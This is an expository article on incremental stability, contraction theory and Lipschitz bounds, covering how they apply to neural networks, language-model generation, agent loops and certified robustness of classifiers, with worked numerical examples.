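# Incremental stability as a test of whether a model's behaviour stays consistent under perturbation

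## Incremental stability, contraction and Lipschitz bounds

Incremental stability comes from control theory, the study of systems that change over time and how to steer them. The sequence of states a system passes through is called a trajectory. A system is incrementally stable if any two trajectories that start close and receive similar inputs stay close, and usually draw together. The state might be the temperature of a heated room or, in a neural network, the list of activations at each layer or everything the network holds in memory after each word of a conversation.

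Incremental stability bears on whether a neural network keeps behaving as it otherwise would have when something perturbs it slightly, such as a typo in the prompt, rounding in the weights, or a different remark three turns earlier. We usually have no description of the correct behaviour to check against, but the unperturbed model can serve as the comparison. We can run the system twice, with and without the perturbation and with everything else equal, and measure the distance between the two trajectories. If the distance shrinks to zero, the perturbation has no lasting effect on the states. It may still have a lasting effect on the decisions, because a tiny difference in state can change a close choice. Mathematics that is about a century old can sometimes prove a bound on this distance.

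### One equilibrium or every pair of trajectories

The usual notion of stability, Lyapunov stability, concerns a single equilibrium, a state in which the system remains if left alone, such as a pendulum hanging straight down. The equilibrium is stable if the pendulum stays close to it after a small push, and asymptotically stable if friction also brings the pendulum back to rest there. One can prove asymptotic stability by finding a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory and reaches its minimum only at the equilibrium.

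A network processing a text has no such equilibrium, because new input keeps arriving. Robots that learn by imitation have the same problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes in an appendix that the standard extension of Lyapunov's idea to systems with inputs still has the state settling at a fixed point, which generally doesn't happen in imitated tasks. Incremental stability compares trajectories with each other instead, so it doesn't need an equilibrium.

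For linear systems, incremental stability is equivalent to ordinary stability. If two solutions of xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ receive the same input, the input cancels in their difference, which evolves by the matrix A alone, like a solution with no input. A nonlinear system, however, can stay bounded while its trajectories move apart. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (Manchester, Revay and Wang, 2021) gives two examples. A double pendulum has bounded motion and an energy function that never rises, yet it moves chaotically after a large initial swing. In a standard recurrent network (one that feeds its state back into itself at every step), sigmoid activations keep the state within a bounded interval, but nearby trajectories can still separate rapidly inside it. Checking that a network's activations stay within bounds therefore does not show whether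 two runs stay close together.

A system may not be incrementally stable even if all its trajectories converge to the same point. *Convergent systems vs. incremental stability* (Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller, 2013) gives the example of a point on a line that moves towards zero at speed 1 until it is within distance 1, then slows down. Every trajectory ends at zero, but a pair that starts at 1,000 and 1,001 stays 1 apart for 999 units of time, and a pair that starts further out keeps its separation for longer.

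*Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016) gives a worse case. At each step, the state turns around a moving reference point by an angle equal to its distance from that point, and the distance halves. Two states in the same direction from the reference, at distances 100 and 100 + π, start about 3.1 apart. One step later they are on opposite sides of the reference, about 101.6 apart, although both eventually converge to it. Inside a closed, bounded region that trajectories never leave, convergence to a single bounded trajectory does imply incremental stability, but for a system like this one the guarantee would have to allow for the jump from about 3 to over 100.

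Conversely, an incrementally stable system can have unbounded trajectories. In Tran and colleagues' system xₜ₊₁ = xₜ/2 − t/2 − 1, the difference between any two trajectories halves at every step, but all of them go to minus infinity. Incremental stability compares a system's trajectories only with each other, so two runs can match even when both behave badly.

### The definitions

Tran and colleagues trace incremental stability to work on forced oscillators by the German mathematicians Erich Trefftz in the 1920s and Rolf Reissig in the 1950s. Joseph LaSalle wrote of "extreme stability" in 1957, and Taro Yoshizawa developed the theory under that name. The definitions that control theorists now use come mostly from *A Lyapunov approach to incremental stability properties* (Angeli, 2002), which fitted the subject into the existing framework for systems with inputs.

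Write xₜ and x′ₜ for the states of two trajectories after t steps. With identical inputs, the system has *incremental asymptotic stability* if one function β bounds the distance between every pair:

‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ ≤ β(‖x₀ − x′₀‖, t)

The function β(s, t) must be zero when the initial difference s is zero, increase with s, and fall to zero as t grows. Control theorists call such functions class KL. A single β must work for all pairs of starting states, which is why the two slow or spiralling systems above fail.

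The decay may be slow. Tran and colleagues discuss the map that sends x to x/√(x² + 1), for which the best β is s/√(1 + ts²/4). An initial difference of 1 can still be 0.27 after 50 steps and 0.03 after 5,000.

Inputs differ too, of course, and *incremental input-to-state stability* adds a term for them:

‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ ≤ β(‖x₀ − x′₀‖, t) + γ(largest input difference so far)

Here γ is another increasing function with γ(0) = 0. If the inputs are equal, the second term vanishes and the condition reduces to the first definition, as *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) notes for the discrete-time case. If the inputs keep differing slightly, the trajectories need not converge, but they must end up within a distance of each other that depends on the size of the input difference.

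Lyapunov's methods can be used to prove incremental stability by treating two copies of the system as a single system with twice as many variables. The states in which both copies agree form a "diagonal" in the doubled space, and the original system is incrementally stable exactly when the doubled system is stable with respect to that diagonal. To prove this, one looks for a Lyapunov function V(x, x′) that is zero when the copies agree and decreases whenever they don't. The doubled system also describes a paired run, an experiment that runs a model once with a disturbance and once without.

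For numerical work the exponential version is the most useful, and Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, state it in discrete time. Let dₜ be the distance between the two states after t steps and eₖ the distance between the inputs at step k. The system qualifies if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for every pair of starts and every pair of input sequences,

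dₜ ≤ C·ρᵗ·d₀ + Σ C·ρᵗ⁻ᵏ·eₖ  (sum over k from 1 to t)

The first term is what remains of the initial difference. A fraction ρ survives each step, so ρᵗ survives after t steps. In the second term, each input difference enters at its own step k and decays over the t − k steps that follow. A difference from ten steps ago has weight ρ¹⁰, and the latest has weight 1. The constant C allows for temporary growth. While the inputs agree, the distance can never exceed its starting value if C = 1, but it may rise fivefold before it decays if C = 5.

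### Fifty steps of a scalar system

The smallest system that shows all this is xₜ₊₁ = ρxₜ + uₜ, whose state is a single number. Here C = 1, and the bound is exact if all the differences have the same sign. Suppose two copies start 1 apart and their inputs differ by 0.01 at every step. After 50 steps, the two terms of the bound are as follows.

| ρ | Left of the initial difference | Accumulated from inputs | Total distance |
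|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1.1 | 117 | 12 | 129 |

With ρ = 0.9, the influence of the starting state halves about every 6.6 steps and has almost disappeared. What remains comes almost entirely from the inputs, whose contribution can't exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the run.

With ρ = 1.1, every difference grows over time. The input difference of 0.01 at the first step alone grows to more than 1 by the fiftieth. The formula still gives the correct distance for this linear system, but the system falls outside the definition because ρ is above 1, and the distance has no upper limit as the run gets longer.

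In the row for 0.99, the system is incrementally stable by the definition, yet the distance after 50 steps is exactly what it was at the start. The ceiling on the input part is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the same as the starting distance, so the inputs add back whatever the initial difference loses. Reporting that a system "is incrementally stable" is therefore of little use without ρ, C and the length of the run. C matters just as much as ρ. With ρ = 0.9 and C = 10, the distance after 50 steps is only guaranteed to be at most 1.05, slightly more than at the start.

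### Contraction and its test on the Jacobian

Applying the definition directly requires checking every pair of trajectories. Contraction theory replaces this with a condition on single states. It grew out of Stefan Banach's 1922 theorem that a map which shrinks every distance by a fixed factor below 1 has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the map repeatedly leads there from any starting point. In *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, Davydov and Bullo (2024) trace the idea from Banach through Lewis, Demidovich and Krasovskii, who applied it to differential equations, to the 1998 paper by Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine that coined the term "contraction analysis". Researchers rediscovered the idea repeatedly, and Davydov and Bullo list eight names in the literature for identical or nearly identical conditions. They argue that a single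 framework can now cover them all. Bullo, Coogan and colleagues apply that framework to optimisation and machine learning in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*.

The test uses the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives that turns a very small change δ in the present state into the resulting change Jδ in the next. One also chooses a way to measure length: a positive definite matrix M, possibly different at each state, which gives δ the squared length δᵀMδ. This is the contraction metric. In discrete time, with x⁺ for the state that follows x, the condition is

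J(x)ᵀ M(x⁺) J(x) ≤ ρ² M(x)  for every state x, with ρ < 1

which means that each small displacement, in whatever direction, shrinks by at least the factor ρ in one step. In continuous time J is the Jacobian of the velocity, Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory, and the condition becomes

JᵀM + Ṁ + MJ ≤ −2λM  for every state and time, with λ > 0

The left side gives the rate of change of the squared length, so squared lengths decay at rate 2λ and lengths at rate λ.

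Checking the eigenvalues of J at each state can't replace the metric M, because they can all be less than 1 in magnitude while displacements still grow. Two matrices that Manchester and colleagues use in discussing linear models show this. Let A have rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), and let B have rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both have eigenvalues 0 and 0.5, so a system that applies either one repeatedly is stable. But a nonlinear system may alternate between them as its Jacobian changes from state to state. The displacement (1, 0) then becomes (0, 2) under B and (4, 0) under A, quadrupling every two steps. To rule out such growth, lengths must shrink in a single metric defined consistently across all the states.

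Matrix A alone shows how the choice of metric affects contraction. In ordinary distance, it stretches (0, 1) to (2, 0) before any shrinking begins. If differences in the second coordinate count four times as heavily, A shrinks every displacement to at most 0.71 of its weighted length from the first step on. The early growth therefore came from how distance was measured. Converting the bound back to ordinary distance introduces the constant C, which here is 4, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest.

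The metric used to measure differences must not shrink toward zero over time. If it scales lengths by a quarter at each step, a system that doubles every difference will seem to halve them. Tran and colleagues therefore require fixed upper and lower bounds on the metric, and observe that Lohmiller and Slotine's definition did not state both explicitly.

The result for very small differences extends to finite ones. A line between the two starting states can be treated as a chain of many points, each a tiny displacement from the next and all moving under the system with the same inputs. By the Jacobian condition, each link shrinks by the factor ρ per step, so the whole chain does too. The chain may bend, but it still joins the two trajectories, so the distance between them can't exceed its length and is at most a constant times ρᵗ. This argument requires the condition to hold everywhere the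 chain passes, including states that neither trajectory visits, so measuring Jacobians along one observed run is not enough.

Tran and colleagues prove that a system whose one-step map is continuously differentiable contracts in some metric if and only if it is exponentially incrementally stable. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, describe such a metric as hard to find by hand for general nonlinear systems. They review numerical searches for one, some of which train a neural network to supply it.

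### Lipschitz constants, incremental gain and Lyapunov exponents

Most results about neural networks use the Lipschitz constant instead. The Lipschitz constant of a map f is the smallest number L such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. For a differentiable map, it equals the largest norm of the Jacobian at any point, which is the greatest factor by which f stretches a small displacement.

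If f is one step of a system and L is below 1, Banach's theorem applies and the system contracts with ρ = L and C = 1. The converse holds only in the right metric. For example, matrix A contracts even though its Lipschitz constant in ordinary distance is about 2.06.

A finite Lipschitz constant does not imply stability. Constants can multiply when maps are applied in sequence, so 50 steps with L = 1.1 can have a combined constant as high as 117, which allows a small difference to grow more than a hundredfold. Every feedforward network with the usual activation functions has a finite Lipschitz constant, so for a network of fixed depth the useful question is how large the constant is. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but it is often very loose.

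In continuous time, a velocity field can have a large Lipschitz constant and still pull trajectories together. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, split the velocity into f(x) = −γx + φ(x), where −γx is decay towards zero at rate γ and φ(x) is the rest. If the Lipschitz constant of φ is no larger than γ, the decay offsets any stretching and the distance between two trajectories never grows. This borderline property is called weak contraction. Kuang and Lin prove that in two common norms (the sum of absolute differences and the largest single difference) every weakly contracting field with a finite Lipschitz constant has this form, so a search over such systems in those norms reduces to a search over Lipschitz functions. Davydov and Bullo show that a continuous system with a Lipschitz velocity field F contracts exactly when the discrete update x + αF(x) contracts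 for some positive step size α. A layer of a residual network has the same form as this update, since it adds a correction to its input.

The Lipschitz idea also applies to whole sequences. The *incremental gain* of a system is the Lipschitz constant of its map from input sequences to output sequences. It is the smallest γ such that, for any two runs from the same starting state and over any length of run, the total squared difference between the outputs is at most γ² times the total squared difference between the inputs. For the scalar system with its state as output, the gain is 1/(1 − ρ), which is 10 for ρ = 0.9 and 100 for ρ = 0.99; for ρ = 1.1 no finite gain exists. Because both runs start from the same state, a gain bound alone does not show how quickly the effect of a different starting state fades.

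The *Lyapunov exponent* of a trajectory is the average logarithmic rate per step at which a very close neighbour separates from it. The exponent is positive when the two diverge and negative when they converge. In the scalar example it is ln ρ, which is about −0.105 for ρ = 0.9 and +0.095 for ρ = 1.1. In a nonlinear system it describes the long-run average along one trajectory, while a contraction bound covers every pair of trajectories at every step.

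### What follows from contraction

In a contracting system, the effect of the starting state fades over time. With ρ = 0.9 and C = 1, at most about half a percent of an initial difference remains after 50 steps, whether that difference was a typo or an instruction that somebody wanted the system to keep. The guarantee assumes that both runs receive the same inputs afterwards. If each run's outputs become its later inputs, the inputs may differ, and one has to analyse the whole feedback loop.

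A lasting disturbance has a bounded effect on a contracting system. Davydov and Bullo show that if a continuous-time system contracts at rate c, and a unit change in the input changes its velocity by at most ℓ, then two runs end up no further apart than ℓ/c times the largest difference between their inputs. When an input drifts slowly, a contracting system follows its moving equilibrium, and Bullo and colleagues show that it lags by at most ℓ/c² times the speed of the drift. Tsukamoto and colleagues apply the same reasoning to learned controllers by treating the network's approximation error as another disturbance. The final distance from the target trajectory is then proportional to that error.

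Contraction also survives some ways of joining systems together. For example, suppose two scalar systems each keep half of their own state per step. If the first also feeds 0.6 of its state into the second, the combination still contracts, though the second settles after the first does. If each feeds 0.6 of its state into the other, a difference common to both grows by a factor of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per step, as in the bottom row of the table. With couplings of 0.4, the factor is 0.9 and the pair contracts. Feedback between stable parts preserves contraction only when the coupling is weak enough relative to the parts' own decay. The theorems reviewed by Davydov and Bullo and by Tsukamoto and colleagues are, in effect, ways of calculating how weak it must be.

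Simchowitz and colleagues show that errors can grow exponentially when the feedback is learned. They construct pairs of physical systems, each exponentially incrementally stable both by itself and under its own expert controller, but destabilised by the other system's expert. The demonstrations don't reveal which system the learner faces. Doing nothing would be stable in either case, but it would not imitate the expert. For smooth, deterministic learned controllers, the worst-case error in operation grows with the number of steps H at least as fast as 1.05ᴴ times the error achievable on the demonstration data, up to a ceiling. For H = 100 the factor is about 130, before constants. This exponential growth cannot occur if the learned loop is itself stable. If the controller and the real system together satisfy the exponential bound with constants C and ρ, and the controller has Lipschitz constant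 L, then the error in operation is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the total error along the demonstrations. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, that factor is 30 regardless of the length of the task.

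## Choosing the trajectory, the perturbation and the distance

Before computing a bound, one has to decide what evolves and what counts as time. A language model allows at least four choices. In a single forward pass, activations change from layer to layer. During generation, the text grows one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A conversation or an agent's work advances turn by turn, and training changes the weights step by step. Depending on the choice, the same disturbance may be treated as a different starting state, a different input along the way, or a different map from one state to the next.

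### What evolves

If layers are treated as time steps, the state is the list of activations after a given layer. It has to cover every token position, because a transformer's attention operation mixes information between positions. The network receives its input only once, before the first layer, so a typo or an adversarially altered image changes the initial state. Each layer has its own weights, so the map from one state to the next changes at each step, but contraction theory allows this as long as both runs go through the same sequence of maps. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) call such a path through the layers a vertical trajectory. Their horizontal trajectory follows the newest token's activations at one fixed layer while the model generates text.

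*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys three ways of steering a language model: changing its prompt, editing its parameters and intervening on its activations. If layers are treated as time steps, changing the prompt changes the initial state, and editing a parameter changes the map from one state to the next. Adding a vector to the activations at layer 12 changes the input at step 12.

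If time is measured in tokens, the natural state is the whole text so far. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines the system this way. At each step, either an outside source supplies a token or the model generates one, and the new token is added to the end of the text. The system is deterministic under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Under this definition, changing the opening prompt changes the initial state, while changing text supplied later changes the input.

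This state only grows, so if two texts differ in an early token, their whole states can never converge, and a test has to compare something smaller. Bhargava and colleagues' definition includes a "readout" that returns only the most recent tokens. Two readouts can agree for a while and then separate again, because the old difference is still in the context. A single vector of activations is a poor substitute for the state. Jaca and colleagues found that distances between such vectors were often noisy and reflected differences in meaning poorly, so they compared windows of several tokens.

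When each turn is a time step, the system's design partly determines what belongs to the state and what belongs to the map. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, writes a loop as aₜ₊₁ = F(aₜ), where F puts the latest text into a fixed prompt template and runs the model on it. Rewording the template changes F, but in a chatbot that keeps its instructions at the top of the transcript, the same rewording would change the initial state. If an agent also edits files, those files are part of the state too, because otherwise two runs with identical transcripts may diverge for no visible reason.

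When time is measured in training steps, the state is the weights and any running averages the optimiser keeps. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) treat one training step as the map. They train a network for a while, copy it, perturb the weights of one copy and continue training both on the same data in the same order. Perturbing the weights here changes the initial state, whereas on the other three time axes it changes the map.

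| Time | State | Input shift | Weight change | Adversarial edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Activations at all positions | Different start | Different map | Different start |
| Tokens | Text so far | Start if in the prompt, input if later | Different map | Start if in the prompt, input if later |
| Turns | Transcript, memory and files | Different input, such as a user message | Different map | Input if in a web page, map if in a reused template |
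| Training steps | Weights | Different input, through the data | Different start | Different input, through poisoned data |

Random choices are also inputs. If two runs draw different random numbers, the distance between them reflects both the perturbation and the noise. Kwok and colleagues therefore give both copies the same noise. Paired runs of a language model likewise need either greedy decoding or a shared random seed.

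An adversary adds no new term to the bound but picks the most damaging perturbation from the permitted set, so whether a tight bound can hold depends on how large that set is. Bhargava and colleagues searched for short prompts to put in front of Wikipedia passages, using models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. With at most ten freely chosen tokens, they could make the passage's true next word the model's top choice more than 97% of the time. With four or fewer, they could also make the model's top choice some words it had ranked among the least likely. No tight bound on the output can hold over every ten-token prefix, though one might hold over single typos.

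### When the map itself changes

The definition of incremental stability compares two trajectories of one system. If rounding or fine-tuning has altered the weights, the two runs follow different maps f and g, and they can separate at the first step even from the same start. Contraction still limits the damage if the maps are close. Suppose that f contracts with factor ρ, and that f(z) and g(z) are at most d apart for every state z. Let xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) and yₜ₊₁ = g(yₜ). Going from one new state to the other by way of f(yₜ) gives

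‖xₜ₊₁ − yₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖f(xₜ) − f(yₜ)‖ + ‖f(yₜ) − g(yₜ)‖ ≤ ρ‖xₜ − yₜ‖ + d

At every step the existing distance shrinks by the factor ρ and the difference between the maps adds at most d. After t steps,

‖xₜ − yₜ‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖x₀ − y₀‖ + d(1 + ρ + … + ρᵗ⁻¹) = ρᵗ‖x₀ − y₀‖ + d(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ)

In the long run the trajectories end within d/(1 − ρ) of each other, which is 10d for ρ = 0.9 and 100d for ρ = 0.99. Only f has to contract, not the changed map. Unlike a typo, a changed map perturbs the trajectory at every step, so its effect need not fade.

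For example, let f(x) = 0.9x + 1 and g(x) = 0.89x + 1, as if someone had rounded a weight. The two maps differ by 0.01 times the state, which is unbounded over all real numbers. But if both runs start at zero, they stay between 0 and 10, so d = 0.1 is enough, and the bound on the distance between them is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The runs settle at 10 and about 9.09, which are about 0.91 apart.

Tsukamoto and colleagues prove this bound for a general contraction metric. In ordinary distance, the constant C again multiplies the term d/(1 − ρ). Davydov and Bullo's continuous-time bound for lasting disturbances also covers a weight change, if we treat the parameters as a constant input. That bound requires the same contraction rate at every parameter value in the range.

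### What a better metric costs

Let A now be the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Both its eigenvalues are 0.5, but like the earlier A it can more than double a difference in one step, because its norm in ordinary distance is about 2.12. If we multiply the second coordinate by 8 before measuring, the entry 2 becomes 0.25 and the norm falls to about 0.64, so the system contracts in this metric. In the original distance, this guarantees only that a difference stays below C × 0.64ᵗ times its starting size, with C = 8, which allows temporary growth by a factor of up to 8.

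| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest actual growth | 2.12 | 2.03 | 1.51 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Bound from the metric | 5.12 | 3.28 | 2.10 | 1.35 | 0.86 |

A heavier weight lowers ρ but raises C. With a weight of 100, ρ is 0.51 and C is 100. After five steps the bound is 3.45, four times larger than with a weight of 8, but after twenty steps it is over seven times smaller. The best metric therefore depends on how long the system runs. No metric can bring ρ below 0.5, because a matrix's norm is never smaller than the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue, which is 0.5 here.

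Sometimes reweighting the coordinates isn't enough and the type of norm matters. Kuang and Lin prove that a two-dimensional linear system in continuous time cannot contract in any weighted version of their sum-of-differences or largest-difference norms if it rotates faster than it decays. For example, a spiral that decays at rate 1 while turning at rate 2 is stable and contracts in a weighted Euclidean distance, but a search restricted to the other two norms would not show this.

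### Fixed depth and long runs

A network of three layers that each apply A can enlarge a difference by a factor of 1.51, even though thirty more layers would shrink it to almost nothing. Asymptotic decay therefore doesn't limit how much a network of fixed depth can enlarge a difference. That limit is the Lipschitz constant of the whole stack.

This also means that a network of fixed depth can have a usable bound without contracting, because the sum in the changed-map formula is finite for any finite number of steps, even when ρ is above 1. If each of 50 layers stretches differences by a factor of at most 1.1 and rounding moves each layer's output by at most 0.01, the bound is about 12, the same sum as for the scalar system with ρ = 1.1. Whether that is acceptable depends on the scale of the outputs.

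The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the logarithm of the factor by which a perturbation grows over all the layers, divided by the number of layers. An exponent of 0.1 means growth by a factor of 2.7 over 10 layers and 148 over 50. Storm, Linander and Bec (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, show that at finite depth the largest exponent depends on the input. They find ridges of large positive exponents that divide the input space into the regions a network assigns to different classes. A classifier has to be sensitive to perturbations somewhere to separate the classes, and averaging over many inputs can hide the thin regions where it is sensitive.

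*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) adds a penalty on large values of these exponents to the training loss of neural ODEs. A neural ODE is a network with continuous depth, whose activations follow a differential equation. The penalty made the networks more robust to adversarial inputs in classification tasks with two-dimensional data.

Generation, agent loops and training can run for many steps, so the decay rate matters more. Any experiment still covers only a finite number of steps. Tacheny defines convergence only over the iterations observed and doesn't claim that it continues beyond them.

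### Distances between texts

Contraction is a difficult condition to apply to text because text is discrete. Suppose a deterministic loop takes a text and returns a text, and we measure distance by the number of single-character edits between two texts. If the loop shrank every distance by a factor below 1, two texts one edit apart would become identical, because edit distances are whole numbers. A chain of single edits connects any two texts, so all texts would give the same output. Allowing temporary growth only delays this. With C = 5 and ρ = 0.9, every starting text would lead to the same text from the sixteenth step on. Strict contraction in edit distance over all texts is therefore too strong a requirement for any useful loop. One can instead restrict the texts and edits under study, bound the growth without requiring decay (as certificates based on edit distance do), or choose another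 distance.

The other distances disagree with one another. If the probability of one of two candidate tokens falls from 0.501 to 0.499, the change is tiny, but the greedy choice switches to the other token and every later token follows from a different text. Jaca and colleagues saw this pattern when they slightly altered the numerical representation of a prompt. While both runs chose the same tokens, the distance between their hidden states stayed small and sometimes shrank. The distance jumped once a token differed. For the same pair of runs, some of their distance measures showed an abrupt step at that token and others showed a gradual rise.

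Agreement in probabilities doesn't guarantee agreement in hidden states either, at least between models with different weights. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that score each output by the dot product of a vector for the input and a vector for that output. Applying an invertible matrix to all the input vectors, and the inverse of its transpose to the output vectors, leaves every probability unchanged, so raw distances between hidden states can be large even when the outputs are identical. One could try to correct for this by finding the matrix that best maps one model's hidden states onto the other's.

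Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have nearly equal output probabilities even when no linear map relates their representations. They make a second model from the first by shuffling which vector belongs to which output and moving the input vectors to match. As the output vectors get longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) goes to zero. The input vectors don't change, and there is still no linear map between one model's and the other's. The models differ on outputs that both consider very unlikely, and the divergence gives these little weight. A distance based on the variation in log-probabilities does bound how dissimilar the representations can be.

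The size of an edit can be a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Inserting "not" is a small edit that reverses a sentence's meaning, and a good paraphrase may keep the meaning while changing nearly every word. Studies of loops often use sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that places texts of similar meaning close together. These vectors are a measurement of the text and leave out some of what determines the next turn.

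Distances between weights have similar problems. Reordering a network's hidden neurons moves its weights a long way without changing what it computes. Kwok and colleagues compared weight distance with the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss along a straight line between two trained networks, relative to the networks' own losses. The two measures rose together in small image classifiers but showed little or no correlation in fine-tuned language models.

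### What a test has to specify

A claim of incremental stability is testable once it specifies the state, the time axis, the set of perturbations, the distance, the horizon and the tolerable change in output. These choices can differ widely from one test to another.

| | Image classifier | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Activations | Transcript and customer database |
| Time | Layers | Turns |
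| Perturbations | Any pixel change of Euclidean length up to 0.5 | One synonym swapped in the first message |
| Distance | Euclidean distance between class scores | Number of database fields that differ |
| Horizon | 20 layers | 10 turns |
| Tolerated output change | None in the top class | None in the refund decision |

For the classifier, the effect of the distance on the decision can be calculated. The classification stays the same if the top class leads by more than the perturbation can change the gap between scores. There is no such formula for the agent, whose two runs may differ only in the database field that records the refund.

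## Certifying feedforward networks with Lipschitz bounds

Given a Lipschitz constant for a classifier, one run is enough to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change its decision.

### The margin certificate

Let F be the network's map from an input to a list of scores, one per class, and suppose that its Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance is at most L. The classifier picks the class y with the highest score. The margin M is the gap between that score and the next highest. A perturbation δ changes the scores by some vector v, whose length is at most L‖δ‖. The lead of y over a rival class j then changes by

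|v_y − v_j| ≤ √2·‖v‖ ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖

The factor √2 comes from the worst case, in which the top score falls by some amount a and the rival's score rises by a. The lead shrinks by 2a, while the vector of changes has length √2·a. Since y leads every rival by at least M, the decision cannot change while √2·L·‖δ‖ is below M. The certified radius is therefore

r = M / (√2·L)

One establishes L once for the network, then runs the network on each input to find M and divides M by √2L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks built for this purpose, gives the formula for other norms. The √2 becomes 2 if we measure both inputs and scores by the largest single difference, and 1 if we use the sum of absolute differences.

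If L = 1 and the margin is 0.4, the certified radius is 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.2828. Researchers usually report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.1412, 0.2824 and 0.4235), with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The certificate covers the first two, the second only narrowly, but not the third. It can't rule out a perturbation of length 108/255 that changes the decision, though no such perturbation may exist.

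These perturbations are small. One of length 36/255 could change a single colour value by 36 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values of an image from CIFAR-10 (a dataset of 32 × 32 images in ten classes) by about 0.65 of a level each. A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same throughout the radius, even if it is wrong. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model's prediction is both correct and certified at the stated radius.

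A margin M is informative only relative to L, because multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both M and L by 100 and leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Bounding L after training

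The simplest bound on a feedforward network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and the ReLU activation (which replaces negative values with zero) has constant 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, show that the correct constants are 1/4 for the sigmoid function and 1/2 for softmax, where earlier papers had used 1 for both. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of 1/4 would inflate the bound by a factor of 4¹⁰, more than a million.

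Even with correct constants, the product is often far too large, because it assumes that every layer stretches most in the direction in which the previous layer's output changed. Suppose a network's first layer doubles coordinate one and halves coordinate two, a ReLU follows, and the second layer halves coordinate one and doubles coordinate two. Each layer has norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But the network leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its true constant is 1. For ten copies in sequence, the true constant is still 1, but the bound exceeds a million and the certified radius shrinks in proportion.

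Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. Deciding whether any perturbation within a given radius changes a ReLU network's decision is NP-complete. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) mentions one exact method that uses mixed-integer programming, which in effect searches through the combinations of active and inactive neurons. The paper notes that such programs quickly become intractable.

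Between the product and the exact value lies a family of methods that began with LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. It starts from an inequality about pairs of runs. Let a be the difference between a neuron's inputs in two runs, and b the difference between its outputs. The slope of a ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so b lies between 0 and a, and

b(a − b) ≥ 0

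This is an incremental quadratic constraint. For an activation whose slopes lie between α and β, it becomes (b − αa)(βa − b) ≥ 0. LipSDP gives each neuron i a weight wᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for weights such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖ΔF‖² ≥ Σ wᵢ·bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

whatever values the differences take. The right side is never negative, so ‖ΔF‖ can't exceed L‖Δx‖. A semidefinite program, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, finds the weights that allow the smallest L.

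For the two-layer example, weights of 0.5 and 8 are enough to prove L = 1. The left side minus the right side equals (d₁ − b₁/2)² + (d₂ − 2b₂)², where d₁ and d₂ are the differences in the two input coordinates. This sum is never negative, so the method recovers the true constant, whereas the product gave 4.

The bound is not always tight, because the constraints treat each neuron separately. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. At most one of its two neurons is active at any x, but the constraints allow both to have slope 1 at once, so the best bound provable from them is 2.

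LipSDP's other weakness is the amount of computation it needs, since a single program has to cover every neuron in the network. ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani published in 2024, breaks the program into a sequence of small problems, one per layer. A faster variant replaces these problems with closed-form formulas.

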